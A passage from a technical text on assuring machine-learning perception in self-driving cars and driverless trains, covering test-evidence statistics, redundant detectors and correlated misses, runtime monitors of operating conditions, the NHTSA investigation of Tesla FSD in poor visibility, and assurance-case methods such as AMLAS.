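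A test set also stops providing independent evidence once developers train on the failures they find in it. Choosing among versions causes a similar problem, even with fresh data. If ten versions are all exactly at the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

Evidence from service is harder to carry over to a new version or a new city. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to cases where there is a stated confidence that the new version or city is no worse than the old one. They assume that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which is enough to support the 95% claim.

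| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch. This is because the calculation for the old version started from 90% prior confidence that it met the engineering goal, while the new calculation starts from the weaker claim that the new version is probably no worse. If developers can justify the original prior for the new version directly, they will need fewer miles by starting again from that prior.

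In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) studied an easier case, in which an unchanged vehicle moves from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. They left software changes for later work.

Developers can make test data easier to reuse by recording the software version, the conditions and the type of every failure. Salako and Muhammad show that logs that count failures without separating false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

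## Redundant detectors and shared errors

Designers combine detectors because the probability that two independent detectors miss the same obstacle is the product of their miss probabilities. If two independent detectors each miss a stopped car in one approach in 9,000, both miss it in one approach in 81 million. That is about 1.23 × 10⁻⁸ per approach, just below the limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ derived for the city car.

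Two independent detectors need only 33,000 approaches without a miss to confirm that limit, at 97.5% confidence for each, instead of the 240 million for a single detector. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated similar reductions for automated driving. In their most favourable case, two independent networks cut the test data from 1.5 trillion images to about 52 million.

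### Voting rules

A voter combines the detectors' outputs into one. The table shows the effect of three voting rules on three independent detectors that each miss 4% of obstacles and raise a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes.

| The system reports an obstacle if | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least one detector does | 0.0064% | 3.0% |
| At least two do | 0.47% | 0.03% |
| All three do | 11.5% | 0.0001% |

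In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) call these rules affirmative, consensus and unanimous. None of them can recover an obstacle that every detector misses.

### Six camera channels on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues propose an obstacle detection system for driverless freight trains that favours reporting an obstacle at every stage. Each module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network. The module's voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and uses the shorter distance if their estimates differ. If the channels' outputs continue to differ, the voter also signals an error.

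The train carries three of these modules, and another voter brakes the train as soon as they disagree. So unless a voter fails, the train keeps running towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it. The design is called "three-out-of-three" because all three modules have to agree that the track is clear.

The drawback is more unnecessary braking. If each channel raised one false alarm every 100 hours, at different times, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours. The study calculates only the rate of missed obstacles.

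The top event in Gleirscher and colleagues' fault tree for one module is "no obstacle reported although one is present". This can happen if the channels contradict each other and a momentary hardware fault keeps the voter from choosing the safe result, or if both channels fail at once, in their cameras or in their image processing. The tree leaves out design faults in the voters and other conventional parts because Gleirscher and colleagues assume that development to SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level, has removed them.

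A Markov model then assigns probabilities to these failures. It describes the module as a set of states with a rate for each transition between them. In every cycle, each channel senses, perceives and communicates, and then the voter decides. Each step can succeed or fail, and software adds up the probabilities of all sequences that end in a wrong result without an error signal. The miss probabilities of the two channels remain variables, so engineers can insert measured values later. Camera and voter faults contribute very little, so the module's miss probability is essentially the product of the two channels' miss probabilities.

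### From 4% per channel to an hourly rate

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the train encounters an obstacle or degraded images twice a day. The calculation is then:

- One module: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016
- Three modules: 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹
- Hazard rate: 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 290 times lower than the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) repeats the conclusion that the combined system can meet that rate.

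The study reports a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but its inputs give 2/24 × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. A later passage puts each module below 2 × 10⁻⁴, which fits the higher value. The mistake does not affect the final result, because the three-module calculation starts from 0.0016. One module is far above the limit at either rate. Two modules would reach 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, still about twice the limit, so the design needs the third.

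### Comparing the image regions behind each result

Separate cameras, wiring and power supplies give good reason to believe that the hardware of the two channels fails independently. Gleirscher and colleagues propose checking the image processing for independence by running both channels on the same test images and identifying the pixels essential to each result. A chi-squared test then checks whether the regions used by the two channels are statistically related. If they are, the developers retrain the network on different data or change its structure.

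This comparison can reveal that both channels depend on the same feature, such as the shadow under a vehicle, but it does not measure how often they miss the same obstacle. For example, one channel may rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on its texture, yet dusk can hide both. The comparison can also find a harmless dependence. Two good detectors should both respond to the pixels that show the obstacle, so the image regions they respond to will move together from image to image even if their misses are independent.

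If the test finds no dependence, it may have had too few images to detect it. The test also compares only the two channels within each module, which covers 3 of the 15 pairs among the six channels. For the other 12 pairs, which are across modules, the study relies on the modules having different training and image recognition software.

### Searching for overlooked types of obstacle

Gleirscher and colleagues also propose a test for types of obstacle that a channel never detects. It is based on the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to get every type of coupon at least once. With 100 equally common types, the average is 519 draws.

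In this test, the coupons are classes of obstacle images. For the neural network, two images are in the same class if one can change gradually into the other without altering the network's output along the way. For the conventional channel, two images are in the same class if the program follows the same execution path for both.

Developers draw random obstacle images from a large database until they have seen every class, and repeat this many times. If many images fit no class, the network needs more training. Otherwise, the developers assume that one undetected class remains and calculate how many more runs would very probably include it. If those runs do not reveal a new class, they conclude with a stated confidence that the list of classes is complete.

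That conclusion holds only for types at least as common as the one they supposed. A type that makes up one image in a million needs about three million draws to have a 95% chance of appearing, as under the zero-failure rule. The test also cannot find an obstacle that is missing from the database. A good result for each channel would not show that the channels' remaining misses fall on different obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues report no results from applying either test to a real detector.

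### A small share of common misses

The hazard rate depends heavily on how many misses all the channels share. If all six channels share 1% of each channel's misses, the probability of a common miss is 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004 per encounter. At two encounters a day, common misses alone give a hazard rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

| Share of a channel's misses common to all six | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the limit |
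|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |
| 0.003% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| 0.1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 33 times higher |
| 1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 330 times higher |
| 10% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,300 times higher |

The train meets its limit only if at most about one miss in 33,000 is common to all channels. Several causes could make shared misses more frequent than this. Fog and darkness reduce contrast for every camera. An unusual object, such as a toppled crane, may be missing from the training data of all three networks, especially if their developers used the same public dataset. A grey concrete block on grey ballast is hard to detect by any method.

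Channels can fail together even if they are independent within each condition. Suppose each channel misses 1% of obstacles in good light and 31% at dusk, and 10% of encounters happen at dusk. The average miss probability is still 4%. But all six channels miss an obstacle at dusk with probability 0.31⁶, or about 0.0009, which gives a hazard rate of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 74 times the limit. Developers have to multiply the channels' miss probabilities within each condition before averaging across conditions, because multiplying the averages underestimates the hazard rate.

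Multiplying the average failure probabilities of two redundant sensors in a fault tree wrongly assumes that the sensors fail independently. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) compares such a tree with a Bayesian network that also includes shared environmental conditions.

### Bad weather that the cameras can detect

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that bad weather can affect both channels of a module, but argue that the sensors can detect it. In fog, consecutive images look the same and show no recognisable shapes, while images of sandstorms and snow look like random noise. They expect at least one of the two channels to detect such conditions and trigger an emergency stop, so the channels need to be independent only when neither does.

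This answer is reasonable for fog thick enough to blind the cameras, but less so for mist. A freight train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² from 120 km/h needs about 1.1 km to stop. If the cameras can see 500 m of track, their images still contain many shapes, but an obstacle becomes visible too late for the train to stop. The answer also doesn't cover an unusual object in clear weather, which gives no warning.

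### Measured overlap between detectors

The usual measure of overlap is the correlation ρ between the errors of two detectors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same inputs. If both have the miss probability *p*, then

*P*(both miss) = *p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

For small *p*, even a weak correlation adds more to the probability that both detectors miss than the *p*² term does. With *p* = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, the detectors miss together about 11 times as often as independent ones would.

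Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 between small networks that classified the same images after training on the same data. Training on separate data lowered the correlations to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using a different architecture hardly changed them. Chi-squared tests rejected independence in every case. On the images where the networks were most confident, their errors coincided almost completely, so a voter would have detected no disagreement. Penalising common errors during training reduced the correlation, but strong penalties also made the individual networks much less accurate.

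Showing the networks different views of the same object lowered the average correlation more, to about 0.25. The tasks were simple, using handwritten characters and tiny photographs, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results do not apply directly to cameras, LiDAR or radar.

More recently, Nagao and Machida ran five object detectors of different designs on simulated street images. The first detector was wrong on 19.4% of objects, counting both misses and false detections. The share on which all detectors were wrong fell to 9.6% with two detectors and 6.8% with three, but only to 5.0% with four and 4.4% with five. If the errors were independent, the share for five would be roughly 0.02%, judging by the results for pairs.

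Five cameras placed up to 60 cm from the centre and feeding the same detector still had 9.7% common errors, about the same as two different detectors on one camera. Detectors from the same family also shared more errors. Two versions of YOLO were both wrong on about 15% of objects, compared with 7% for the best pair of different designs. This supports using two different methods in each train module, but not assuming that their errors are independent.

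### Camera and LiDAR

Detectors that use different types of sensor should share fewer errors. For example, a low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar's distance measurements. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera detector with a LiDAR detector on 187,544 objects from nuScenes.

| | All distances | Within 10 m |
|---|---|---|
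| Camera misses the object | 53.6% | 18.7% |
| LiDAR misses the object | 39.8% | 15.6% |
| Both miss it, if independent | 21.3% | 2.9% |
| Both miss it, measured | 31.2% | 5.2% |

These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.40 over all distances and 0.16 within 10 m. Part of the overlap over all distances arises because both sensors miss more objects at long range. The miss rates are high because they count every annotated object in single frames, not whole approaches. Cao and colleagues did not analyse weather or light, so the effect of rain or darkness on the overlap remains open.

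The next table applies some of the measured correlations to two channels that each miss 4% of obstacles. This is only an illustration, because the correlation may differ when misses are rarer.

| Source of the correlation | ρ | Both channels miss |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed independence | 0 | 0.0016 |
| Camera and LiDAR within 10 m | 0.16 | 0.0077 |
| Small networks with different views | 0.25 | 0.011 |
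| Small networks with the same images | 0.57 to 0.74 | 0.023 to 0.030 |

If the three modules were still independent, a correlation of 0.16 within each would give a rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which meets the limit. A correlation of 0.25 would give 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just above the limit. The design can therefore tolerate some dependence within a module but almost none between modules.

Adding more sensors does not necessarily help. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that software can freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines them, so even different sensors can contribute outdated data.

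### Testing the combination directly

Developers can avoid assuming independence by testing all six channels together and counting the obstacles that all of them miss. At two encounters a day, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows a common miss in 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters. Confirming this at 95% confidence takes 2.5 million independent encounters without a common miss. If the channels were known to be independent, about 120 encounters without a miss by any channel would be enough to confirm a miss rate of at most 4% for each, so testing without assuming independence takes about 20,000 times as much data.

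Gottschalk and colleagues show that confirming a sufficiently low correlation between two detectors takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. Smaller joint tests are still worthwhile, because even a few hundred obstacles at dusk can reveal a strong overlap in the detectors' errors.

### Random faults and design faults

Railway standards distinguish random hardware faults from systematic ones, such as design faults. A worn-out capacitor stops one computer at an unpredictable time, when a second will probably still be working. A programming mistake is present in every copy from the start and affects all of them on the same input. Gleirscher and colleagues explain that the 2018 edition of EN 50129 therefore allows designers to use redundancy to make a system fail-safe against random hardware faults only.

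The draft new edition of CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026) describes diversity as a defence against common-cause failures, in which a single cause makes several supposedly independent items fail. It has separate clauses for the independence of items and for defence against systematic faults.

Diversity reduces common design faults but does not remove them. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that program versions written by different people failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Twenty-seven of the programs passed all one million tests, but the others did not fail independently, and some shared failures even across different agents and programming languages.

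A trained network's misses are systematic too, since it normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. They look random only because nobody knows which image will come next. That uncertainty justifies assigning a probability to a miss, but not multiplying the miss probabilities of several networks. Werling and colleagues similarly write that, in road vehicles, technical measures can often deal with common causes of hardware and software faults, but using different sensor principles can only reduce the common causes of poor perception.

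Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the EN 5012x standards alone are not enough to certify their system, and they turn to UL 4600, which allows for faults left by imperfect training. Yet they also use a rule from EN 50129 to argue that the train need not detect simultaneous faults in all three modules, although nearly all of a module's failure rate comes from image processing rather than hardware.

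*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) suggests allocating part of the permitted rate of dangerous random failures to the errors of the learned component. For the freight train, designers could reserve half of the 10⁻⁷ per hour for obstacles that all six channels miss for a common reason. At most about one in 67,000 of a channel's misses could then be shared by all six in this way.

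## Detecting in operation that the conditions no longer hold

The bounds derived so far apply only while the vehicle stays within its specified conditions. Fog can form during a trip and dirt can build up on a lens, so the vehicle needs a runtime monitor, a function that checks during operation whether the conditions still hold or whether an output can be trusted. The hazard rate has to include the monitor's own errors.

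### The hazard rate inside and outside the conditions

If the vehicle stops driving itself as soon as the monitor detects that it has left the conditions, then

hazard rate = share of time inside × rate inside + share of time outside × share missed × rate outside

The share missed is the fraction of the time outside that the monitor fails to detect. In an invented example, a vehicle is outside its conditions 2% of the time and the monitor misses 5% of that. The hazard rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour inside and 10⁻⁴ outside:

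0.98 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.02 × 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.98 × 10⁻⁷ + 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

Half of the hazards occur in a thousandth of the operating time. Without a monitor, there would be about ten times as many hazards in total.

The formula also limits how much of the time outside the conditions the monitor may miss. If the limit for all operation is 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour, operation inside the conditions uses up 98% of it, and the monitor may miss only 0.1% of the time outside. If all exits last equally long, confirming this under the zero-failure rule requires 3,000 independent exits without a miss. If developers halve the hazard rate inside the conditions, the monitor may miss about 2.5% of the time outside, and confirming that requires about 120 exits.

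Developers seldom know the hazard rate outside the conditions, because they test mostly inside them. It is also hard to justify the formula's assumption that the time the monitor misses is no more dangerous than the rest of the time outside. That assumption is cautious if the monitor misses only thin mist. But if a low sun hides a stopped car from the camera and also disturbs a monitor that uses the same image, the detector and the monitor fail together. If the hazard rate in the missed time were five times the average outside, the second part of the formula would rise to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

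### What a monitor can check

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what each one examines. The simplest monitors compare measured attributes, such as rainfall, position or time of day, with the limits in the specification. Those limits could come from the region that Christensen and colleagues compute from recorded data. Because these monitors follow explicit rules, engineers can verify them like conventional software. But they cover only specified attributes that a sensor can measure.

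Other monitors check whether the input resembles the training data. They can react to a disturbance that nobody listed, such as an unusual haze, but they also reject unfamiliar images that the detector would have handled correctly.

Monitors can also examine the detector's own behaviour. A low confidence score, disagreement among several networks, or an object that keeps disappearing may indicate an error even when the image looks ordinary. Patel and Jung's uncertainty thresholds are an example of this approach, and their results show that a threshold chosen in one condition may not work in another.

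Ryan and McDermid argue that developers should first probe the trained model to find where it works, then build the monitor around those limits. Retraining can shift the limits, so the monitor may have to change too. They present no experiments and are unsure how feasible the approach is.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on the detector that looks for the runway during landing. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The second compared four image properties, such as brightness, with their distribution in the training data and rejected extreme values. The third recorded the values in the network's last layer whenever it detected a training runway correctly, and enclosed groups of these values in boxes. In operation, it rejected detections whose values fell outside every box.

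The table shows the results for the 2,212 ordinary test images, converted into shares of the wrong and of the correct results.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Position and network values | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
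| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting the same number at random would have removed 41% of the errors. Only the check of network values was clearly better than chance. Adding the image check to the other two made the system reject many more correct results without lowering the error rate among accepted images.

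Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. The overlap is about what three unrelated monitors would produce. Dario and colleagues also conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in a safety-critical system. The monitors were deliberately simple and the detector was small, so better designs may achieve more. The test also counted a detection as wrong unless it closely matched the runway's outline, so some of the errors are runways found in slightly the wrong place.

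### The same monitors in fog and noise

A monitor of the conditions has to detect when the system leaves them, but it does not have to predict individual errors. The image check did better at detecting departures from the conditions. The landing system is specified for clear daylight, so artificial fog takes it outside its conditions.

| Fog | Detector error rate | Images rejected by image check | Images rejected by network check |
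|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24% | 40% | 13% |
| Medium | 26% | 79% | 14% |
| Heavy | 29% | 95% | 17% |

The image check missed 5% of the images in heavy fog, as in the invented example, but 60% in light fog. The network check barely reacted to the fog. Under the strongest pixel noise, the detector failed on most images, and the network check rejected only 6% of the wrong results. Dario and colleagues explain that the check relies on the same network that the noise disrupts. They recommend checking the conditions and the image before the detector runs, then using the network check on the images that pass. The position check could not help in these tests because the dataset has no weather measurements and the fog did not change the aircraft's position.

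These figures are for single images. A vehicle records many images a second, so developers can require several alarms in a row before the vehicle reacts. This filters out isolated false alarms but delays the response, and it doesn't help if the monitor accepts every image of the same thin fog. Ryan and McDermid point out that developers also have to decide whether the system can tolerate brief or even fairly frequent departures from its conditions.

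False alarms matter because the vehicle is inside its specified conditions most of the time. Suppose it is outside them 2% of the time, and a monitor raises an alarm during 95% of that time and during 5% of the time inside. Only 28% of the alarm time is then justified, and drivers may learn to ignore the alarms.

### Vision-language models as condition sensors

Building a separate sensor or classifier for every condition in a long specification would be expensive. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, can recognise the conditions without special training. The team collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs, weather and problems such as hard-to-read signs.

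The way the model was prompted had a large effect on accuracy. When GPT-4o received all 232 labels in one list, it named the right one for 40% of the images. Dividing the list among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs, raised this to 59%, and giving each expert step-by-step criteria raised it to 73%. Asking the model to check its first answer lowered accuracy from 40% to 36%. Asking it to identify the type of road first lowered accuracy to 22%, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second.

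With the best wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73%, Llama 4 Maverick 67% and Molmo-72B 45%. Maverick was best on weather, at 77% to Gemini's 69%, but there were only 120 weather images, so the difference is about ten images.

A monitor that missed 27% of the time spent outside the specified conditions would raise the total in the invented example to 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The share missed in real operation could be higher, because the test images show each condition clearly and mostly in daylight. The 73% figure also does not count false alarms, since each image had only one label. On a second dataset with broader categories, Gemini found 98% of the labelled elements, but 29% of its reports were wrong. GPT-4o found 92%, with 18% of its reports wrong. Ünal and colleagues note that a false report could trigger an unnecessary stop, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

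Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for the models to serve as a vehicle's only condition sensor. They recommend them for tasks such as checking a route in advance, where people can correct mistakes. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. Developers would still have to measure the newer models' misses, false alarms and response times on images from the vehicle's own camera. The best wording required about 24,000 tokens of text per image, and the image had to be sent five times.

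### A confidence score for automated valet parking

A monitor can output a score for how much the current conditions weaken the safety argument, instead of a yes-or-no answer. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) developed such a score for a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians.

One method starts with a list of what the car has to be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions that affect each ability. A hazard analysis then traces how those conditions could lead to a collision, and a fault tree records the result. The tree is converted into a Bayesian network with a node for each event. Further nodes represent how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how thoroughly developers have tested the detector, and how uncertain its outputs are. That uncertainty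 is estimated by running the detector several times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs.

During operation, the car enters the measured weather, light and speed into the network, which recalculates the confidence score. Suppose the confidence is 99% in dry weather and 80% in rain, and it rains 10% of the time. The score is 97% before any measurement and falls to 80% when the sensor detects rain.

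This calculation assumes the sensor's report is correct. If the sensor reported rain during 90% of rainy periods but also during 10% of dry ones, only half of its rain reports would be right, and the score after such a report should be about 90%. A network that includes the sensor's error rates could account for this.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the score in a simulator with changing weather, but they did not compare it with how often the detector was right. Experts supply the initial probabilities, so a score of 80% does not mean that the detector works 80% of the time. The limits learned from simulated drives also need checking, because the printed rules place some drives at 60 km/h in dry weather both inside and outside the permitted conditions. The method's main advantage is that it traces each monitored condition back to a hazard, so engineers can see why a change in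 the weather lowers the score.

### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

After detecting an exit, the vehicle can slow down until its remaining detection range is enough for its speed, hand over to a driver, or stop. The table gives the time and distance for each, assuming that cars brake at 2 m/s², freight trains brake at 0.5 m/s², and a handover takes 10 s. A driver may need less time than that if watching the road and more if reading.

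| Response | City car, 40 km/h | Motorway car, 120 km/h | Freight train, 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down by a quarter | 1.4 s, 14 m | 4.2 s, 122 m | 17 s, 486 m |
| Hand over at constant speed | 10 s, 111 m | 10 s, 333 m | No driver on board |
| Stop | 5.6 s, 31 m | 17 s, 278 m | 67 s, 1,111 m |

Slowing down is the quickest response, but it helps only if developers have shown that the detector is reliable enough at the lower speed. During a handover, the vehicle relies on impaired perception until the driver is ready, unless the vehicle also slows down. A car that stops in a motorway lane in fog may be hit from behind, and driving on to a safer place takes longer.

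The two-part formula leaves out the time needed to respond. This adds a third part:

exits per hour × share detected × response time in hours × rate outside

Suppose the 2% of time outside the conditions consists of half an hour of fog every 25 hours. With a response time of 10 s, the third part is 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the same 2% consists of fog banks that each last one minute, the vehicle leaves its conditions 1.2 times an hour, and the third part rises to 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is more than the other two parts combined, although the monitor is equally accurate in both cases.

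### Entering a fog bank

In the parking study by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, the worst fog class has a visibility below 60 m. A car that enters such fog at 120 km/h needs 69 m to stop even if it brakes immediately at 8 m/s², about as hard as most cars can on a dry road. Even a perfect monitor would therefore react too late to avoid hitting a stopped car at the limit of visibility if it reacted only inside the fog. During a 10 s handover, the car would travel more than five times the visibility distance.

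With a half-second delay and comfortable braking at 2 m/s², the car can stop within 60 m only if it enters the fog at no more than 52 km/h. Slowing to that speed from 120 km/h takes 9.4 s and 225 m, so the car has to detect the fog bank at least that far ahead. A check of the current image's overall brightness or contrast may not detect the fog in time. The car needs to recognise fog in the distance or receive a warning from vehicles ahead. Otherwise, it has to drive more slowly wherever sudden fog is likely.

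### Tesla's driving software in reduced visibility

A US investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software concerns this kind of monitor. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates using only cameras, and the driver must supervise it. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, opened the investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

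On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents to examine. Tesla introduced a system to detect degraded camera performance in 2021, when it began removing radar from its cars. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash.

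Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each one, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor and the detector therefore failed together, which the two-part formula does not account for.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. NHTSA reports that, according to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it.

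We cannot tell from the crashes how often the monitor fails, because they exclude drives on which an alert worked. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. In July 2026, its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the monthly distance driven with FSD, but that figure would not show how much of the driving took place in fog or glare.

The letter also asks for the times that determine whether a driver can respond: from when an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it, from detection until the alert, and from the alert until FSD switches off. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asks about changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards.

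The agency also asks whether several public statements match what the system can do, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". It believes the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions were impairing FSD or that they had to intervene. A driver can see fog through the windscreen without knowing how much the cameras still detect.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about individual crashes, driver alerts and false braking. News coverage up to 5 December 2026 showed neither a recall nor an end to the investigation, which was apparently still open.

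## Putting the specification into an assurance case

An assurance case combines the conditions, the hazard rate, the error limits, the test results and the monitor in one argument. The operational design conditions form the context, because the claims apply only to a system designed for those conditions. The tolerable hazard rate belongs in the top claim, the limits on perception errors become sub-claims, and the test results are the evidence. Anything the tests cannot confirm, such as the independence of the test encounters, has to appear as an assumption.

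### A detector on a shunting locomotive

Suppose a driverless locomotive moves wagons around a fenced depot, and its detector has to find people on the track. The hazard is that the detector reports "track clear" when someone is there. The locomotive encounters a person once in 100 hours and is outside its specified operating conditions 1% of the time. All values are invented.

| Element | Content |
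|---|---|
| Top claim | The hazard occurs at most 10⁻⁵ times per hour |
| Context | Fenced depot, up to 10 km/h, visibility of at least 50 m, clean camera window |
| Strategy | Add the rates inside the conditions, outside them and from other causes |
| Sub-claim 1 | Inside the conditions, the detector misses at most 0.06% of people (6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour) |
| Evidence | 5,000 test encounters without a miss |
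| Sub-claim 2 | The monitor misses at most 3% of the time outside the conditions (3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour) |
| Evidence | 100 exits from the conditions, all detected |
| Sub-claim 3 | All other causes add at most 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Evidence | Fault tree covering the electronics, the voter and the time needed to stop |
| Assumptions | The encounter rate and the time outside are correct, and the tests are independent and representative |

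At one encounter in 100 hours, 6 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour is 6 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. Confirming this rate at 95% confidence takes 5,000 encounters without a miss. For the second sub-claim, the engineers assume the worst case, that the detector misses everyone outside the conditions. That gives 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Because both test results have 95% confidence, the combined confidence is at least 90%.

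A depot operator could run these tests, but the same argument for the mainline freight train, with its limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, would require millions of encounters.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a process for building the part of the assurance case that covers a learned component. In each of six stages, developers produce documents and use them to fill in a template in Goal Structuring Notation. The running example is a camera-based stop sign detector.

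| Stage | What it adds to the argument | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The surroundings, system and safety requirements to which the claims apply | Detect a stop sign within 80 m in 95% of frames |
| 2. Requirements | Testable limits for the model, with reasons why they are sufficient | A detection score of at least 0.90, also in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Evidence that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove signs that British roads do not have |
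| 4. Learning | Reasons for the choice of model and training method | Log each design decision |
| 5. Verification | Results on data kept separate from development | Add images of partly hidden signs in fog and low light |
| 6. Deployment | Evidence that the model still works in the vehicle, and plans for monitoring it | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the vehicle's computer |

Developers often have to go back to earlier stages. If the detector fails in fog during verification, they may need a new robustness requirement and more training images.

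Training data (stage 3) should contain enough examples of every class, while verification data (stage 5) should contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than ordinary driving does. Developers therefore have to weight the verification results by how often each condition occurs in service before using them in a claim like sub-claim 1.

AMLAS takes the safety requirements from the vehicle's hazard analysis and records their correctness as an assumption, so it does not set the hazard rate. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to define precise metrics for the model's requirements and how to justify the data criteria from a safety perspective.

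### Claims with reasons for doubt

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl, covers requirements, hazard analysis, monitors, a learned sensor and later changes to the system. Its notation uses claims, arguments and evidence. A "side claim" gives the reason the sub-claims are enough to support the claim above them. In the depot argument, a side claim would state that the three sources account for the whole hazard without overlapping.

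The templates also include "defeaters", which are explicit reasons for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a recording in which the detector misses a person lying between the rails. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim. If the same ten employees in orange vests appeared in all 5,000 test encounters, the tests would no longer support the limit of 0.06%, although this would not show that the detector misses other people. The developers would have to test with more people and different clothing, or restrict the conditions to staff in orange vests. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for defeaters by building a counter-case to refute the claim.

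Doubt is less prominent in AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues say that developers may need a separate argument for why each description of the context is good enough, but they leave these arguments out of the templates to keep the diagrams clear. They also criticise Bloomfield and colleagues' work for not explaining how to link the argument to the steps of machine-learning development. The two approaches work well together, with AMLAS organising the evidence and a list of defeaters guiding the review.

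### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

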